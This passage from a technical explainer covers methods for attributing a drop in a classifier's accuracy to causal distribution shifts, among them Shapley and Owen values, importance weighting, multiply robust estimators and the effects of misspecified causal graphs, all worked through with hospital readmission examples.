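
### Orders that follow the causal graph

Two of the researchers behind the original method for dividing a change among mechanisms, Janzing and Blöbaum, now argue against averaging over all orders, as co-authors of the Amazon paper. In their view, when the causal order is unique, the Shapley formula averages over "impossible orders". They switch the cause first and then measure what its effect adds. In their main example, the price affects the number of units sold, so the contribution of units sold is

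(average revenue with both switched) − (average revenue with only the price switched).

In case 1, the same rule gives age 7.8 points and kidney disease 7.2.

They support the rule with simulations of price, units sold and revenue. When only one mechanism changed, their estimates and the Shapley shares were both close to the true contributions. When both changed, their estimates were closer than the Shapley shares. But they define the true contribution of units sold by the formula above, so a method that estimates this formula should come closest. The simulations therefore confirm that the estimator works, but not that it estimates the right quantity.

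Calling an order of shifts "impossible" also requires a stronger assumption than the graph supplies. The arrow from age to kidney disease means that a patient's age affects their risk of the disease, not that the town's age distribution changed before the prevalence of the disease did. Kidney disease could become more common among the old in a town that has not aged. If mechanisms can change independently, as the method assumes, they can change in any order.

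A fixed order is much easier to defend when there is a record of which shift happened first. If the town aged in one year and kidney disease spread in the next, the age-first order matches what happened. The hospital may even have measured the error rate between the two shifts, in which case it would not need to estimate that rate for a hypothetical population.

#### Asymmetric Shapley values

Between a single order and all orders there is a range of compromises. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give every order π a weight w(π), with the weights summing to 1, and define player i's share as

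φ(i) = Σ w(π) × [what i adds when the players join in the order π].

Weighting all orders equally gives the ordinary Shapley value. Any other weights keep efficiency, additivity and the null-player property, but generally lose symmetry. With two players, a single number w, the weight of the age-first order, determines both weights. Age's share in case 1 is then 7.8w + 12.6(1 − w). An analyst can therefore report any share from 7.8 to 12.6 points by choosing w, so the choice needs a justification from outside the data.

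Frye and colleagues use causal knowledge to choose the order. One of their schemes allows only orders in which known causes precede their effects, and weights these orders equally. A complete causal graph may allow only one order, while partial knowledge allows many. Another scheme puts effects before causes, which favours immediate causes over distant ones.

Frye and colleagues developed the method to explain a model's predictions. In one experiment, a neural network used 12 inputs from census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight inputs, which left one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but with this restriction it had the largest value of all inputs, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Its value rose because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation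 and working hours, and inputs that come first get credit for the information they carry about later ones. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that offers this calculation in R and Python for users who can put groups of inputs in causal order but not the inputs within a group.

Their main argument against symmetry concerns redundant inputs. If two inputs completely determine each other, they carry the same information, and symmetry forces an equal split even when one is known to cause the other. This argument is weaker for mechanisms, because p(kidney disease | age) already leaves out the part of kidney disease that age explains. In case 2, that mechanism's share is zero in either order.

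The argument does apply when an analyst lets the remaining variables follow the switched ones as they did in the source. Under that definition, age received 6.1 points and kidney disease 1.7 in case 2. Allowing only the age-first order changes the shares to 7.8 and zero, the same as when the players are mechanisms. An analyst can therefore use causal knowledge to choose the players or to restrict the orders. If the players already reflect that knowledge, restricting the orders as well only determines which players are credited with the interactions.

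### Reporting interactions separately

An analyst can also report the interaction separately instead of dividing it between the variables. The report on case 1 would then list 7.8 points for age alone, 2.4 for kidney disease alone, and 4.8 for their interaction. This prevents the common mistake of reading a variable's Shapley share as the effect of shifting that variable alone. In the regression example, the share of x is 0.085, but a shift in x alone would raise the loss by only 0.010.

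Interactions can also be negative. In the earlier linear example where the true slope moved to the model's coefficient, the shift in x raised the loss by 2.0 if it came first and did not change it if it came second. Its share of 1.0 is the average of these two effects and does not equal its effect in either order.

With many shifts, a full list of interactions becomes unreadable, since ten shifts have 1,013 possible interactions among two or more. The separate effects also depend on the direction of the comparison. Swapping source and target in case 1 gives −12.6 points for age alone and −7.2 for kidney disease alone, and leaves the interaction at +4.8. For two or three shifts, reporting the interactions next to the shares seems best.

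Zhou and colleagues at Ant Group take the opposite view, that an explanation is incomplete unless it distributes the interactions in full. Their framework applies to any measure computed from a dataset. In one example, an online service's success rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7%, although it rises from 80% to 90% in one data centre and from 50% to 55% in the other. (The paper prints 95% instead of 90%.) The overall rate falls because the weaker centre now handles 100 requests instead of 20. The players are the number of successes and the number of requests in each centre. The analyst can add up their contributions by centre or by type of count, and the total is always the change in the success rate.

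The framework has three ways to calculate these contributions:

- The ordinary Shapley formula works for any measure.
- If the measure is a smooth function of its parts, the Aumann-Shapley value moves all players from source to target together in small steps and credits each one with the effect of its own movement.
- If the measure is a weighted sum, there are no interactions, and each contribution is the change in a part times its weight.

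Moving everything together avoids the question of joining order, but Mei and Lin point out that the contributions can then depend on the path taken. In case 1, moving the proportion over 75 and the prevalence of kidney disease in equal steps gives 10.2 and 4.8 points, the same as the Shapley formula. In the regression example, moving the mean and the slope in equal steps gives 0.068 for x and 0.167 for y given x, whereas the Shapley formula gives 0.085 and 0.150.

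The choice of players can matter more than the choice of formula. Zhou and colleagues at Ant Group apply their framework to graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 44.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants were admitted. They attribute +14.5 points of the gap to the numbers of applicants and −28.7 to the numbers admitted. These totals are hard to interpret, because a department with fewer female applicants will also admit fewer women. If the players are instead the distribution of applicants across departments and the admission rates within departments, the same data give Shapley shares of −17.8 and +3.6 points. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, while the rates within departments favoured women slightly on balance. Zhou and colleagues reach the same conclusion about where women applied, but their two totals do not separate the effect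 of where women applied from that of the admission rates. They also warn against interpreting such a decomposition causally.

### Regrouping the players

Splitting one player into two can change the share of a third. Suppose that kidney disease became more common among the hospital's older patients in case 1 because the hospital opened a dialysis unit and a nearby clinic closed, and that neither event alone would have brought in any of these patients. An analyst who treats the two events as separate players describes the same source, target and age shift, but age's share falls from 10.2 to 9.4 points. The two events get 2.8 points each, or 5.6 together, instead of the 4.8 they got as a single player.

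The Shapley formula divides every interaction equally among the players involved. Age's share of the 4.8-point interaction fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 because the interaction now involves three players instead of two. Splitting a player doesn't always lower another player's share. If each event had raised the prevalence by 20 percentage points whether or not the other had occurred, age would have kept its 10.2 points.

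Merging players can also change the shares. In case 3, the label relationship gets 2.9 points when age and kidney disease are separate players but 3.2 when the inputs form a single player. An analyst who chooses the players after seeing the results can therefore make a shift look somewhat larger or smaller.

Mei and Lin discuss a partial remedy, the Owen value, which averages only over orders that keep the members of each group together. A group's total is then the Shapley value it would have as a single player, however finely the analyst divides it. With the two events in one group, age gets 10.2 points again and each event gets 2.4. In case 3, grouping the inputs changes all three shares:

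| Rule | Age | Kidney disease given age | Label relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 11.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Owen, with the inputs as a group | 11.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

Both rows add up to 20.4 before rounding. With the Owen value, splitting a player within a group doesn't change the group totals, but the analyst still has to choose the groups. Mei and Lin recommend fixing them before looking at any results and basing them on real relationships among the inputs. They also advise merging players that can't change separately, such as a model version and the data format it requires, because switching one before the other creates a state that could never occur.

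## Estimating the loss under partly shifted data

In the examples so far, the error rate on every partly shifted distribution was known. In practice, the analyst has data from only two of the 2ⁿ populations that n players define, and has to estimate the losses on the rest. In case 3, where the players are age, kidney disease and the label relationship, the analyst has to estimate the loss on six of the eight populations.

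### Reweighting source cases

The usual approach counts some source cases more than others, so that the sample resembles the population a coalition defines. The average loss on the partly shifted distribution p_S is a sum over all possible cases, and it stays the same if we multiply and divide by the source distribution:

Σ p_S(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ p_source(x, y) × [p_S(x, y) / p_source(x, y)] × ℓ(f(x), y).

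The right-hand side is a source average in which each loss is multiplied by the bracket, the importance weight. When the players are mechanisms, p_S and p_source are both products with one factor per variable. The factors outside the coalition are the same in both, so they cancel:

w_S(x, y) = ∏ (j in S) p_target(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ) / p_source(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ).

In case 1, the coalition that contains only the mechanism of kidney disease changes its prevalence among the over-75s from 50% to 90%. Older patients with the disease therefore get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, older patients without it get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and younger patients keep a weight of 1. With 1,000 source cases, the calculation is:

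| Patients | Cases | Errors | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 720 | 36 | 1.0 | 36 |
| Over 75 only | 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Kidney disease only | 80 | 8 | 1.0 | 8 |
| Both | 100 | 40 | 1.8 | 72 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **94** | | **118** |

The estimated error rate is 11.8%, the figure that followed earlier from the known proportions.

Counting works for two yes-or-no variables but not for blood pressure or an image. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate each ratio with two classifiers trained to tell source cases from target cases. The first takes the variable and its parents as input, and the second takes only the parents. The ratio is the odds of "target" from the first classifier divided by the odds from the second.

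Suppose the hospital pools 1,000 source and 1,000 target cases in case 1. Among patients over 75 with kidney disease, 540 come from the target and 100 from the source, so the odds of coming from the target are 5.4. Among all patients over 75, 600 come from the target and 200 from the source, so the odds are 3. Dividing 5.4 by 3 gives the weight of 1.8. If the target sample were a quarter as large, both odds would shrink by the same factor and the weight would not change. For a variable without parents, the odds in the denominator are the number of target cases divided by the number of source cases.

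A mechanism's ratio is the same in every coalition that contains it. Computing the weights for all 1,024 coalitions of ten mechanisms therefore takes at most 20 classifiers.

### Overlap

Reweighting can't make up for cases that the source lacks, so Zhang and colleagues assume that any value a mechanism can produce in the target can also occur in the source, given the same parents. This assumption covers labels too. If no source patient in some group was readmitted, reweighting can't reproduce a target in which some patients in that group were.

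*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) requires overlap in both directions, because its estimator reweights target cases as well as source cases. Its confidence intervals also require that the probability that a case comes from the target, given its inputs, stays between some ε and 1 − ε. With equally large samples and ε = 0.05, the ratio for a whole set of inputs can't exceed 0.95/0.05 = 19.

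Large weights are hard to estimate with a classifier, even where overlap holds. If the true probability of "target" is 0.99 and the classifier outputs 0.98, the estimated odds are 49 instead of 99, which halves the weight. Singh and colleagues clip the predicted probabilities at 10⁻⁶ to avoid extreme weights, which prevents division by zero but still permits weights of about a million.

### The cost of unequal weights

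A weighted average is less precise than an ordinary average of the same number of cases, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

It is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average, provided that losses vary by the same amount in every group. When all weights are equal, it is the actual number of cases. For 1,000 source cases, the weights and effective sample sizes are:

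| Switched mechanisms | Neither | Over 75 only | Kidney disease only | Both | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (case 2, and case 1) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 500 |
| Kidney disease given age (case 1) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 887 |
| Age and kidney disease (case 1) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 317 |

In case 1 the hospital can measure the loss after the full shift directly on its target patients. In case 3 the target's labels have also changed, so the hospital has to estimate that loss from the reweighted source data.

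The figure of 317 is optimistic here because it implies a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The actual standard error is about 2.8 points because the losses vary most in the group with the largest weights. Only 100 source patients have both conditions, and they have to represent more than half of the target.

Rarer groups make this much worse. If only 10 of the 1,000 source patients had both conditions, each would need a weight of 54, and one more error among them would raise the estimated error rate by 5.4 percentage points. The effective sample size would be at most 34.

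Multiplying many ratios similarly reduces the effective sample size. If ten independent variables each shift as much as age does, each halves the effective sample size, and weighting by the full product reduces it from 1,000 cases to about one. When variables depend on each other, the reduction can be larger or smaller than this multiplication suggests. In case 1 it is larger, because the kidney ratio varies only among older patients, who already get more weight from the age ratio.

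These errors affect the shares. If the analyst overestimates the loss of the age-only population in case 1 by 2 points, age's share rises by 1 point and kidney disease's share falls by 1, while the total stays at 15.0.

### Adding a model of the loss

Another way to estimate the loss is to fit a model g(x) on source cases to predict the expected loss from the inputs, then average its predictions over the target's inputs. In the two-variable example, a correct model predicts the four error rates, which average 24.4% over the target in case 3. This method needs no weights, but it fails if the model is wrong.

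Quintas-Martinez and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their method attributes changes in any average outcome, such as wages, so for a classifier the outcome is the loss. When all inputs switch and the label relationship stays in its source state, the estimate is

(average of g(x) over the target) + (average of a(x) × (ℓ − g(x)) over the source),

where a(x) is the estimated weight. The second term uses the model's errors on source cases to correct its predictions for the target.

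The estimate is right if either the model or the weights are right:

- If g is correct, its errors average zero at every x, so the second term vanishes whatever the weights are.
- If the weights are correct, the weighted source average of g equals its target average. The two cancel, leaving the weighted average of the actual losses.

Suppose a model wrongly adds the effects of the two conditions, and so predicts an error rate of 15% for patients with both, instead of 40%. Suppose also that someone leaves kidney disease out of the weights and uses age alone.

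| Model of the loss | Weights | Model alone | Weights alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 24.4% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Additive | Correct | 10.9% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Age only | 24.4% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| Additive | Age only | 10.9% | 17.2% | 18.4% |

In the second row, the estimate from the model alone is 13.5 points too low. The correction adds 0.10 × 5.4 × 25 = 13.5 points, because 10% of source patients have both conditions, their weight is 5.4, and the model underestimates their error rate by 25 points.

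With both parts wrong, the combined estimate is 6.0 points too low. The hospital would then attribute 11.4 points of the rise in case 3 to the label relationship instead of 5.4. In general, the error of the combined estimate is the source average of

(error of the weight) × (true expected loss − predicted loss).

For patients with both conditions, this is (3.0 − 5.4) × 25 points, and they make up 10% of the source, which gives −6.0.

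The product also matters when the loss model and the weights are both only slightly wrong. Sampling noise in an average shrinks like n^(−1/2), but the errors of flexible machine-learning models usually shrink more slowly. If they shrink like n^(−0.3), they are about 6% with 10,000 cases, compared with 1% for the sampling noise, so the bias of either approach alone could exceed the noise. The product of two such errors is only about 0.4%. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues therefore require the product, rather than each error, to shrink faster than n^(−1/2), so a good model of the loss can compensate for slowly improving weights, and vice versa.

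#### One correction per mechanism

The estimate becomes more complicated when a coalition switches some input mechanisms but not others. Take again the coalition in case 1 that contains only the mechanism of kidney disease. The analyst can reach its error rate with two nested regressions:

1. Fit the expected loss g₂ given age and kidney disease on the source. This gives the four error rates of 5%, 10%, 10% and 40%.
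2. Fit g₁, the average of g₂ given age, on the target, where kidney disease has its new prevalence. This gives 5.5% for younger patients and 37% for older ones.
3. Average g₁ over the source's ages: 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 37 = 11.8%.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues add a weighted correction for each regression:

(source average of g₁) + (target average of a₁ × (g₂ − g₁)) + (source average of a₂ × (ℓ − g₂)).

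Here weighting by a₁ makes the target's ages resemble the source's, and a₂ is the ratio for kidney disease given age. The estimator is called multiply robust because it is correct if, at each step, either the regression or its weight is correct. It requires a list of the variables with causes before effects, but not every arrow of the graph. The robustness covers only errors in the fitted models, so if the list puts an effect before its cause, the formula estimates the loss on a different population.

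This approach can take a lot of computation because, with K explanatory variables, a single coalition can need up to K regressions and K weights, and the regressions differ between coalitions. A coalition needs fewer regressions and weights when neighbouring variables in the list are in the same state, or when variables are independent.

#### A test with deliberate errors

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data in which X₁ affects X₂ and both affect an outcome Y. They changed all three mechanisms, drew 1,000 cases per dataset, and repeated this 1,000 times. They made a model wrong by leaving out its quadratic terms. The table gives the average absolute error in the Shapley share of Y's mechanism, which is truly −0.65 under the simulation's settings.

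| Fitted models | Regression alone | Weights alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Weights wrong | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Regression wrong | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Both wrong | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Neural networks | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.041 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.041 | 0.079 | 0.041 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to practice, where nobody knows the correct formula. The combined estimator did as well there as with correct models, although the weights from gradient boosting were poor even with calibrated probabilities. However, the combined estimator had an average error of 0.072 for the share of X₁'s mechanism, compared with 0.058 for the weights from gradient boosting. When both models were wrong, it was also slightly worse than either approach alone for one of the six unobserved populations.

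A second simulation used chains of 10 to 100 variables and measured contributions along one causal order instead of Shapley shares. With 10 variables, the method's average error in the worst-estimated contribution was 0.030, compared with 0.051 for regression and 0.041 for weights. With 100 variables, its advantage was smaller: the error was 0.044, compared with 0.053 for regression and 0.055 for weights.

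### Confidence intervals

A variable's share of the performance change is hard to use without a margin of error, especially when there are few labelled target cases. The intensive-care study by Zhang and colleagues had only 250 patients in its target sample. In their comparison of methods, Singh and colleagues list that study's method as lacking confidence intervals.

In large samples, the combined estimators behave like simple averages with one contribution per case. The analyst can therefore calculate standard errors and confidence intervals from the spread of the contributions. To avoid overfitting, the analyst should fit the models on one part of the data and compute the averages on another.

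A Shapley share combines many estimated losses that come from the same cases, so their errors are correlated. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues handle this with a multiplier bootstrap. They draw a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 for each case, multiply it by the case's deviation from the average contribution, and add the results to the estimated losses. They use the same random numbers for every coalition and then recompute the shares. The spread of the shares over many repetitions gives their standard errors, and no model needs to be retrained.

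They applied this to the hourly wages of 18,137 men and 14,382 women in US survey data from 2015. Women earned $7.91 less on average. Women's education narrowed the gap, and their occupations, given their education, widened it by slightly more. Both effects were statistically significant, but most of the gap came from wage differences between men and women with the same education and occupation. Budhathoki and colleagues got a contrasting result from the same graph and the 1994 census data, but the studies differ in year, outcome and estimator, so the contrast doesn't show that either estimate is wrong.

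#### Intervals for explained variation

Singh and colleagues use the same kind of combined estimator for their aggregate decomposition. Their shares for single variables need new formulas, because a coalition's value is the proportion of variation it explains. The new formulas take a plug-in estimate, which inserts fitted models into the definition as if they were correct, and subtract an estimate of its main bias.

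Concept shift poses a further problem because the partly shifted label relationship is defined by comparing patients with exactly the same source risk, and the usual derivation does not work with such an exact condition. Singh and colleagues therefore round the risk to 20 steps, so that risks from 37.5% to just under 42.5% count as 40%. The intervals then apply to a slightly different quantity, but Singh and colleagues consider 20 steps sufficient.

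The theory behind these intervals requires the error of the fitted loss models to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Good weights can't make up for a wrong model, because the value contains squared differences in loss. The rounded risk must also be accurate enough that the expected number of patients in the wrong step goes to zero as the dataset grows. Singh and colleagues argue that this is possible under suitable conditions on how the risks are distributed near the edges of the steps.

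The researchers checked the intervals in simulations with 2,000 to 16,000 cases. A 90% interval should contain the true value in 90% of repeated samples. As the samples grew, the intervals from the corrected estimators approached this rate, but those from the plug-in estimates did not. The simulated inputs were independent and normally distributed, which makes them easier to work with than real hospital records. In the readmission study, each population supplied 3,750 patients, and the researchers computed the final averages from only the fifth they had set aside for evaluation, so it isn't surprising that they couldn't rank the two leading diagnoses.

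### Sampling coalitions and orders

With many players, the analyst can't estimate the value of every set of players. A common shortcut is to draw joining orders at random, record what each player adds, and average the results. In case 1, age adds 7.8 points in one order and 12.6 in the other. Its share is the average, 10.2, and the standard deviation is 2.4. A random sample of 100 orders would therefore give a standard error of 0.24 points. Sampling is unnecessary with two players, but the same calculation applies with twenty.

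Averaging over more orders reduces only this part of the error. It doesn't remove an error in a coalition's estimated loss, because the same error appears in every order that passes through that coalition.

Singh and colleagues sample coalitions instead of orders. They estimate the value of each sampled coalition, fit the shares to these values by constrained regression, and widen the confidence intervals to account for the sampling error. They rely on Williamson and Feng's result that the sampling error is no larger than the error in the values if the number of sampled coalitions grows at least in proportion to the number of cases.

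In the insurance study, the 31 variables form more than 2 billion coalitions. The researchers drew 3,000, but only 131 were distinct, presumably because the sampling favours coalitions with very few or nearly all of the variables. Estimating one value took about 160 seconds, so estimating all 131 in sequence takes almost six hours. A computer with several processors can estimate them in parallel. Grouping variables reduces the work further but makes the shares less detailed.

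### Accuracy, Brier score and AUC

Accuracy and the Brier score are averages of per-case scores, so an analyst can estimate them directly by reweighting the cases. Precision and the F1-score are ratios of such averages, so the analyst can reweight the numerator and denominator separately and use the change in the ratio as the value of a coalition.

For the AUC, the analyst has to weight each pair of a positive and a negative example by the product of their two weights. The resulting AUC values go into the Shapley formula like any others. But the products make the estimate noisier. In case 1 after the full shift, for example, a pair of patients who each have both conditions has a weight of 5.4² ≈ 29. The formulas for combined estimators and their intervals also have to be derived again, and Singh and colleagues leave the AUC to future work.

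The choice of metric can change both the calculation and the conclusion. Suppose the classifier outputs each patient's true risk of readmission, which is 5%, 10%, 10% and 40% in the four groups, and predicts readmission only when the risk is above 50%. It then predicts "no readmission" for everyone, so its error rate in each group equals that group's risk, as in the original example.

| Population in case 1 | Error rate | AUC |
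|---|---|---|
| Source | 9.4% | 0.718 |
| Only age switched | 17.2% | 0.762 |
| Only kidney disease given age switched | 11.8% | 0.761 |
| Target | 24.4% | 0.733 |

The error rate rises by 15.0 points, but the AUC improves by 0.016. Age and kidney disease each account for about half of this improvement, although age accounts for two thirds of the extra errors. The AUC measures only how well the classifier ranks patients, and the mix of patients in the target data makes ranking slightly easier. A hospital that acts on the yes-or-no predictions should therefore attribute the change in error rate, while one that uses the scores to decide whom to call first may prefer the AUC.

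### Software

As of 2024, the multiply-robust estimator was part of DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal inference. To attribute a classifier's performance with it, the user supplies each case's loss as the outcome. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues also published the code for their experiments, as did Zhang and colleagues and Singh and colleagues. Code released with a paper often stops working when the libraries it depends on change, so before using one of these packages in 2026, it helps to check its latest release and test it on data with a known answer. For example, on a simulated version of case 1, a method that uses mechanisms as players and divides the average loss should return shares close to 10.2 and 4.8 points.

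## What happens when the graph, the variables or the models are wrong

A correct program returns shares of 10.2 and 4.8 points in case 1 only if the analyst specifies that age affects kidney disease, has data on both variables, and fits suitable models. In practice, the graph may contain a wrong arrow, an important variable may be missing, or the models that estimate the losses may be too simple. The classifier may also fit its task badly. Each fault changes what the shares mean, and the analyst can detect only some of them from the data.

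### A reversed arrow

Suppose the analyst draws the arrow from kidney disease to age. The mechanisms of the inputs are then p(kidney disease) and p(age | kidney disease), and the proportions of patients determine both:

| | Source | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has kidney disease | 18% | 58% | 34% |
| Over 75, given kidney disease | 56% | 93% | 88% |
| Over 75, given no kidney disease | 12% | 14% | 45% |

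In case 2, switching only the prevalence of kidney disease raises the error rate from 9.4% to 12.8%, and switching only p(age | kidney disease) raises it to 12.5%. Switching both gives the target's 17.2%. In case 1, the corresponding rates are 17.8%, 11.5% and 24.4%. The Shapley formula turns them into these shares:

| Case | Assumed arrow | Age | Kidney disease | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Age → kidney disease (correct) | 7.8 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
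| 2 | Kidney disease → age | 3.8 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| 1 | Age → kidney disease (correct) | 10.2 | 4.8 | 15.0 |
| 1 | Kidney disease → age | 4.3 | 10.7 | 15.0 |

The two graphs describe the source and the target equally well and differ only in the partly shifted populations they imply. The shares add up to Δ in every row, so you can't detect the error by checking the sum.

In case 2, reversing the arrow moves about half of the 7.8 points to kidney disease, although the disease is no more common at any age than before. In case 1, reversing the arrow also reverses the ranking. Kidney disease adds 8.4 or 12.9 points, depending on the joining order, instead of 2.4 or 7.2.

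A share from the reversed graph is still meaningful, since it describes what happens when kidney disease becomes more common and the patients' ages change with it. But it is a poor basis for deciding what to do. If a prevention programme undid the rise in kidney disease among older patients in case 1, the error rate would fall by 7.2 points. An analyst with the reversed graph would expect a fall of 12.9 points, because in that graph preventing kidney disease also makes the patients younger.

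#### Looking for the error in the data

Researchers can test a graph against data if the graph implies that some variables are independent, perhaps after conditioning on others. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no such independence, whichever way the arrows point. Zhou and colleagues at Amazon simulated an online shop with three possible causes of a change in revenue: the price, the number of page views, and the proportion of views that lead to a purchase. They supplied a graph with all three arrows between these causes reversed. When only the mechanism of the price changed, the Shapley method attributed the change in revenue to more wrong causes than the accounting formulas did. The researchers could not test the graph because it had an arrow between every pair of variables.

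As in the earlier linear example, the number of changed mechanisms is a weak clue. In case 2, the correct graph needs one change and the reversed graph needs two. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that can use such clues. It tests whether a candidate shift in one or a few variables would account for the change in loss in every subgroup, up to a tolerance. An expert then decides which of the candidates that pass are true causes.

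In case 2, a shift in age alone would pass such a test. A shift in kidney disease alone, with age depending on it as in the source, would fail because it leaves the overall error rate 4.4 points too low. In case 1, neither would pass, because age alone brings the error rate to 17.2% and kidney disease alone to 17.8%, while the target's is 24.4%. Both graphs need two changes, so the test doesn't help choose between them. An analyst who doesn't know the direction of the arrow can only report that age accounts for either 4.3 or 10.2 points.

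### Tests with wrong graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested their method with three kinds of incorrectly specified players. They first reversed the arrow in their regression example and changed only the slope of y on x. The method gave x a share of zero with the correct graph, but with the reversed graph it gave both mechanisms nonzero shares that depended on how much the slope had changed.

Their settings allow an exact calculation. If the mean of x stays at 0, the slope falls from 1 to 0.5 and the model's coefficient is 0.9, the loss rises by 0.075. The correct graph attributes all of this rise to y given x, while the reversed graph attributes −0.060 to y and +0.135 to x given y. The smaller slope reduces the variance of y, which by itself would lower the loss, but it also makes x vary more among cases with the same y, which raises the loss by more.

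The next experiment used each variable's overall distribution as a player. In the synthetic dataset with five variables, X₃ received a large share even when its mechanism had not changed, because it depends on two other variables and its overall distribution can change when the relationship between those two does. In ColoredMNIST, colour never received a share, even though one network relied on it. Half of the labels are 0 and half are 1, so both colours stay equally common however closely colour matches the label.

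The last test conditioned every variable on all the others. The results were noisy, especially when two mechanisms had shifted, but the largest share mostly went to the right variable. Case 2 shows how the shares can be inaccurate while the largest still goes to the right variable. If the players are p(age | kidney disease) and p(kidney disease | age), the second is the same in source and target and gets nothing. Age gets all of the explained change, but that is only 3.1 of the 7.8 points. Neither distribution includes the rise in the overall prevalence of kidney disease, which the shift in age caused. Here the analyst can detect the fault from the sum of the shares, provided they estimate the full coalition by reweighting instead of inserting the measured Δ.

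Zhang and colleagues conclude that a wrong graph may still yield reasonable shares, but that these may not be minimal, meaning that they spread the change over more mechanisms than necessary. This describes case 2 well, where one share becomes two, but it is too optimistic for case 1. Both graphs give two shares there, so neither result is more compact, but the two shifts are ranked differently. In the regression example, the shift in y even appears to have improved the model when the graph is reversed. Such results may be acceptable for listing the affected variables, but not for deciding what to fix first.

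### Missing and superfluous arrows

An analyst who leaves out the arrow between age and kidney disease treats them as independent. In case 2, this gives the same shares as reweighting each variable separately, and their sum is 6.1 points too high. The analyst can also see the dependence in the source data, where half of the older patients have kidney disease but only a tenth of the younger ones do.

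Errors in the graph are harder to detect with more variables and fewer cases. In another simulation, Zhou and colleagues at Amazon supplied a graph that treated the three possible causes as independent, although price affected page views and both affected the purchase rate. With 100 cases per period, the method failed to find the right causes, and the software's built-in graph test did not reject the oversimplified graph. Comparing the sum of the shares with the measured change is a weak check here too. They note that the two rarely match exactly when software fits a model to each mechanism, even if the graph is correct.

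The missing arrows caused no error when only the purchase rate's own mechanism had changed. The other two variables then had the same distribution in both periods, so it made no difference how they affected the purchase rate.

Adding an unnecessary arrow is much safer if it points from an earlier variable to a later one. If kidney disease did not depend on age, p(kidney disease | age) would equal p(kidney disease) in both datasets, and the shares would not change. The analyst would only have to estimate a slightly harder distribution.

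In two recent studies of related methods, removing true connections from the causal graph did more harm than adding false ones. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) attributes outcomes to features along the paths of a causal graph. When 25%, 50% or 75% of the arrows were corrupted, removing or reversing arrows made the attributions worse, but adding wrong ones barely changed their quality. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) looks for the causes of anomalies in simulated systems with six observed and four hidden variables. Its accuracy was 88% and 84% in two runs with the true graph. Accuracy was 84% after the researchers added false connections equal to half the number of true ones, and 76% after they deleted half of the true ones. Neither study divides a classifier's loss, but both methods need a graph for the same purpose, to determine which variables affect which.

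When the causal order is known but the arrows are not, the analyst should include every arrow that fits the order. However, the resulting graph can't fail a test of independence, so an error in the order will go unnoticed.

### A missing variable

Suppose the classifier predicts "no readmission" for everyone, so that every readmission is an error, and that nobody recorded age in case 2. The readmission rate rises from 26.7% to 36.5% among patients with kidney disease, because more of them are old, and from 5.6% to 7.3% among patients without it. The relationship between kidney disease and readmission therefore appears to have changed. The Shapley formula attributes 3.8 points to this apparent concept shift and the remaining 4.0 points to kidney disease. The shares are the same with the reversed graph, except that the 3.8 points go to age instead of the label relationship.

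Leaving out kidney disease has a different effect:

| Case | Missing variable | Age | Kidney disease | Apparent concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | Age | not available | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Kidney disease | 7.8 | not available | 0.0 |
| 1 | None | 10.2 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 | Age | not available | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| 1 | Kidney disease | 10.2 | not available | 4.8 |

If the analysis leaves out kidney disease, the share of the performance change attributed to age stays correct in both cases. Kidney disease's share moves to the label relationship, which now includes the path from age through kidney disease to readmission. If the analysis leaves out age, kidney disease's share is also wrong, because age affects both kidney disease and readmission. Leaving out a common cause is therefore more harmful than leaving out a variable that lies between a recorded cause and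 the label.

Singh and colleagues warn that a large share in the concept shift can mean that predictive variables are missing, and that all shares are relative to the variables included. They add that a large share can also reflect different measurement errors or a different definition of the label. The analyst can't tell which explanation is right from the recorded data alone. Measuring the missing variable can resolve this, as it largely did when Cai and colleagues added education to their employment model.

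A substitute for the missing variable also helps. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, study prediction when a hidden cause of inputs and label shifts between datasets. They show that variables which carry information about the hidden cause can improve predictions on new data, even if they don't affect the label themselves. The same idea works for attribution. Suppose the hospital in case 2 doesn't know its patients' ages but knows who is retired. Suppose also that 90% of the over-75s and 10% of the younger patients are retired in both datasets, whether or not they have kidney disease or return to hospital. If the analyst treats retirement as a cause of kidney disease, it gets 4.6 points, and the false share of kidney disease falls from 4.0 to 1.6. The apparent concept shift falls from 3.8 to 1.7. (Before rounding, the shares add up to 7.8.)

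### One hidden cause behind several shifts

A change in a single hidden variable can look like several kinds of shift at once. Reddy and colleagues point out that if the variable affects both the inputs and the label, the distribution of each can change, and so can the distribution of each given the other. Case 2 without age is an example:

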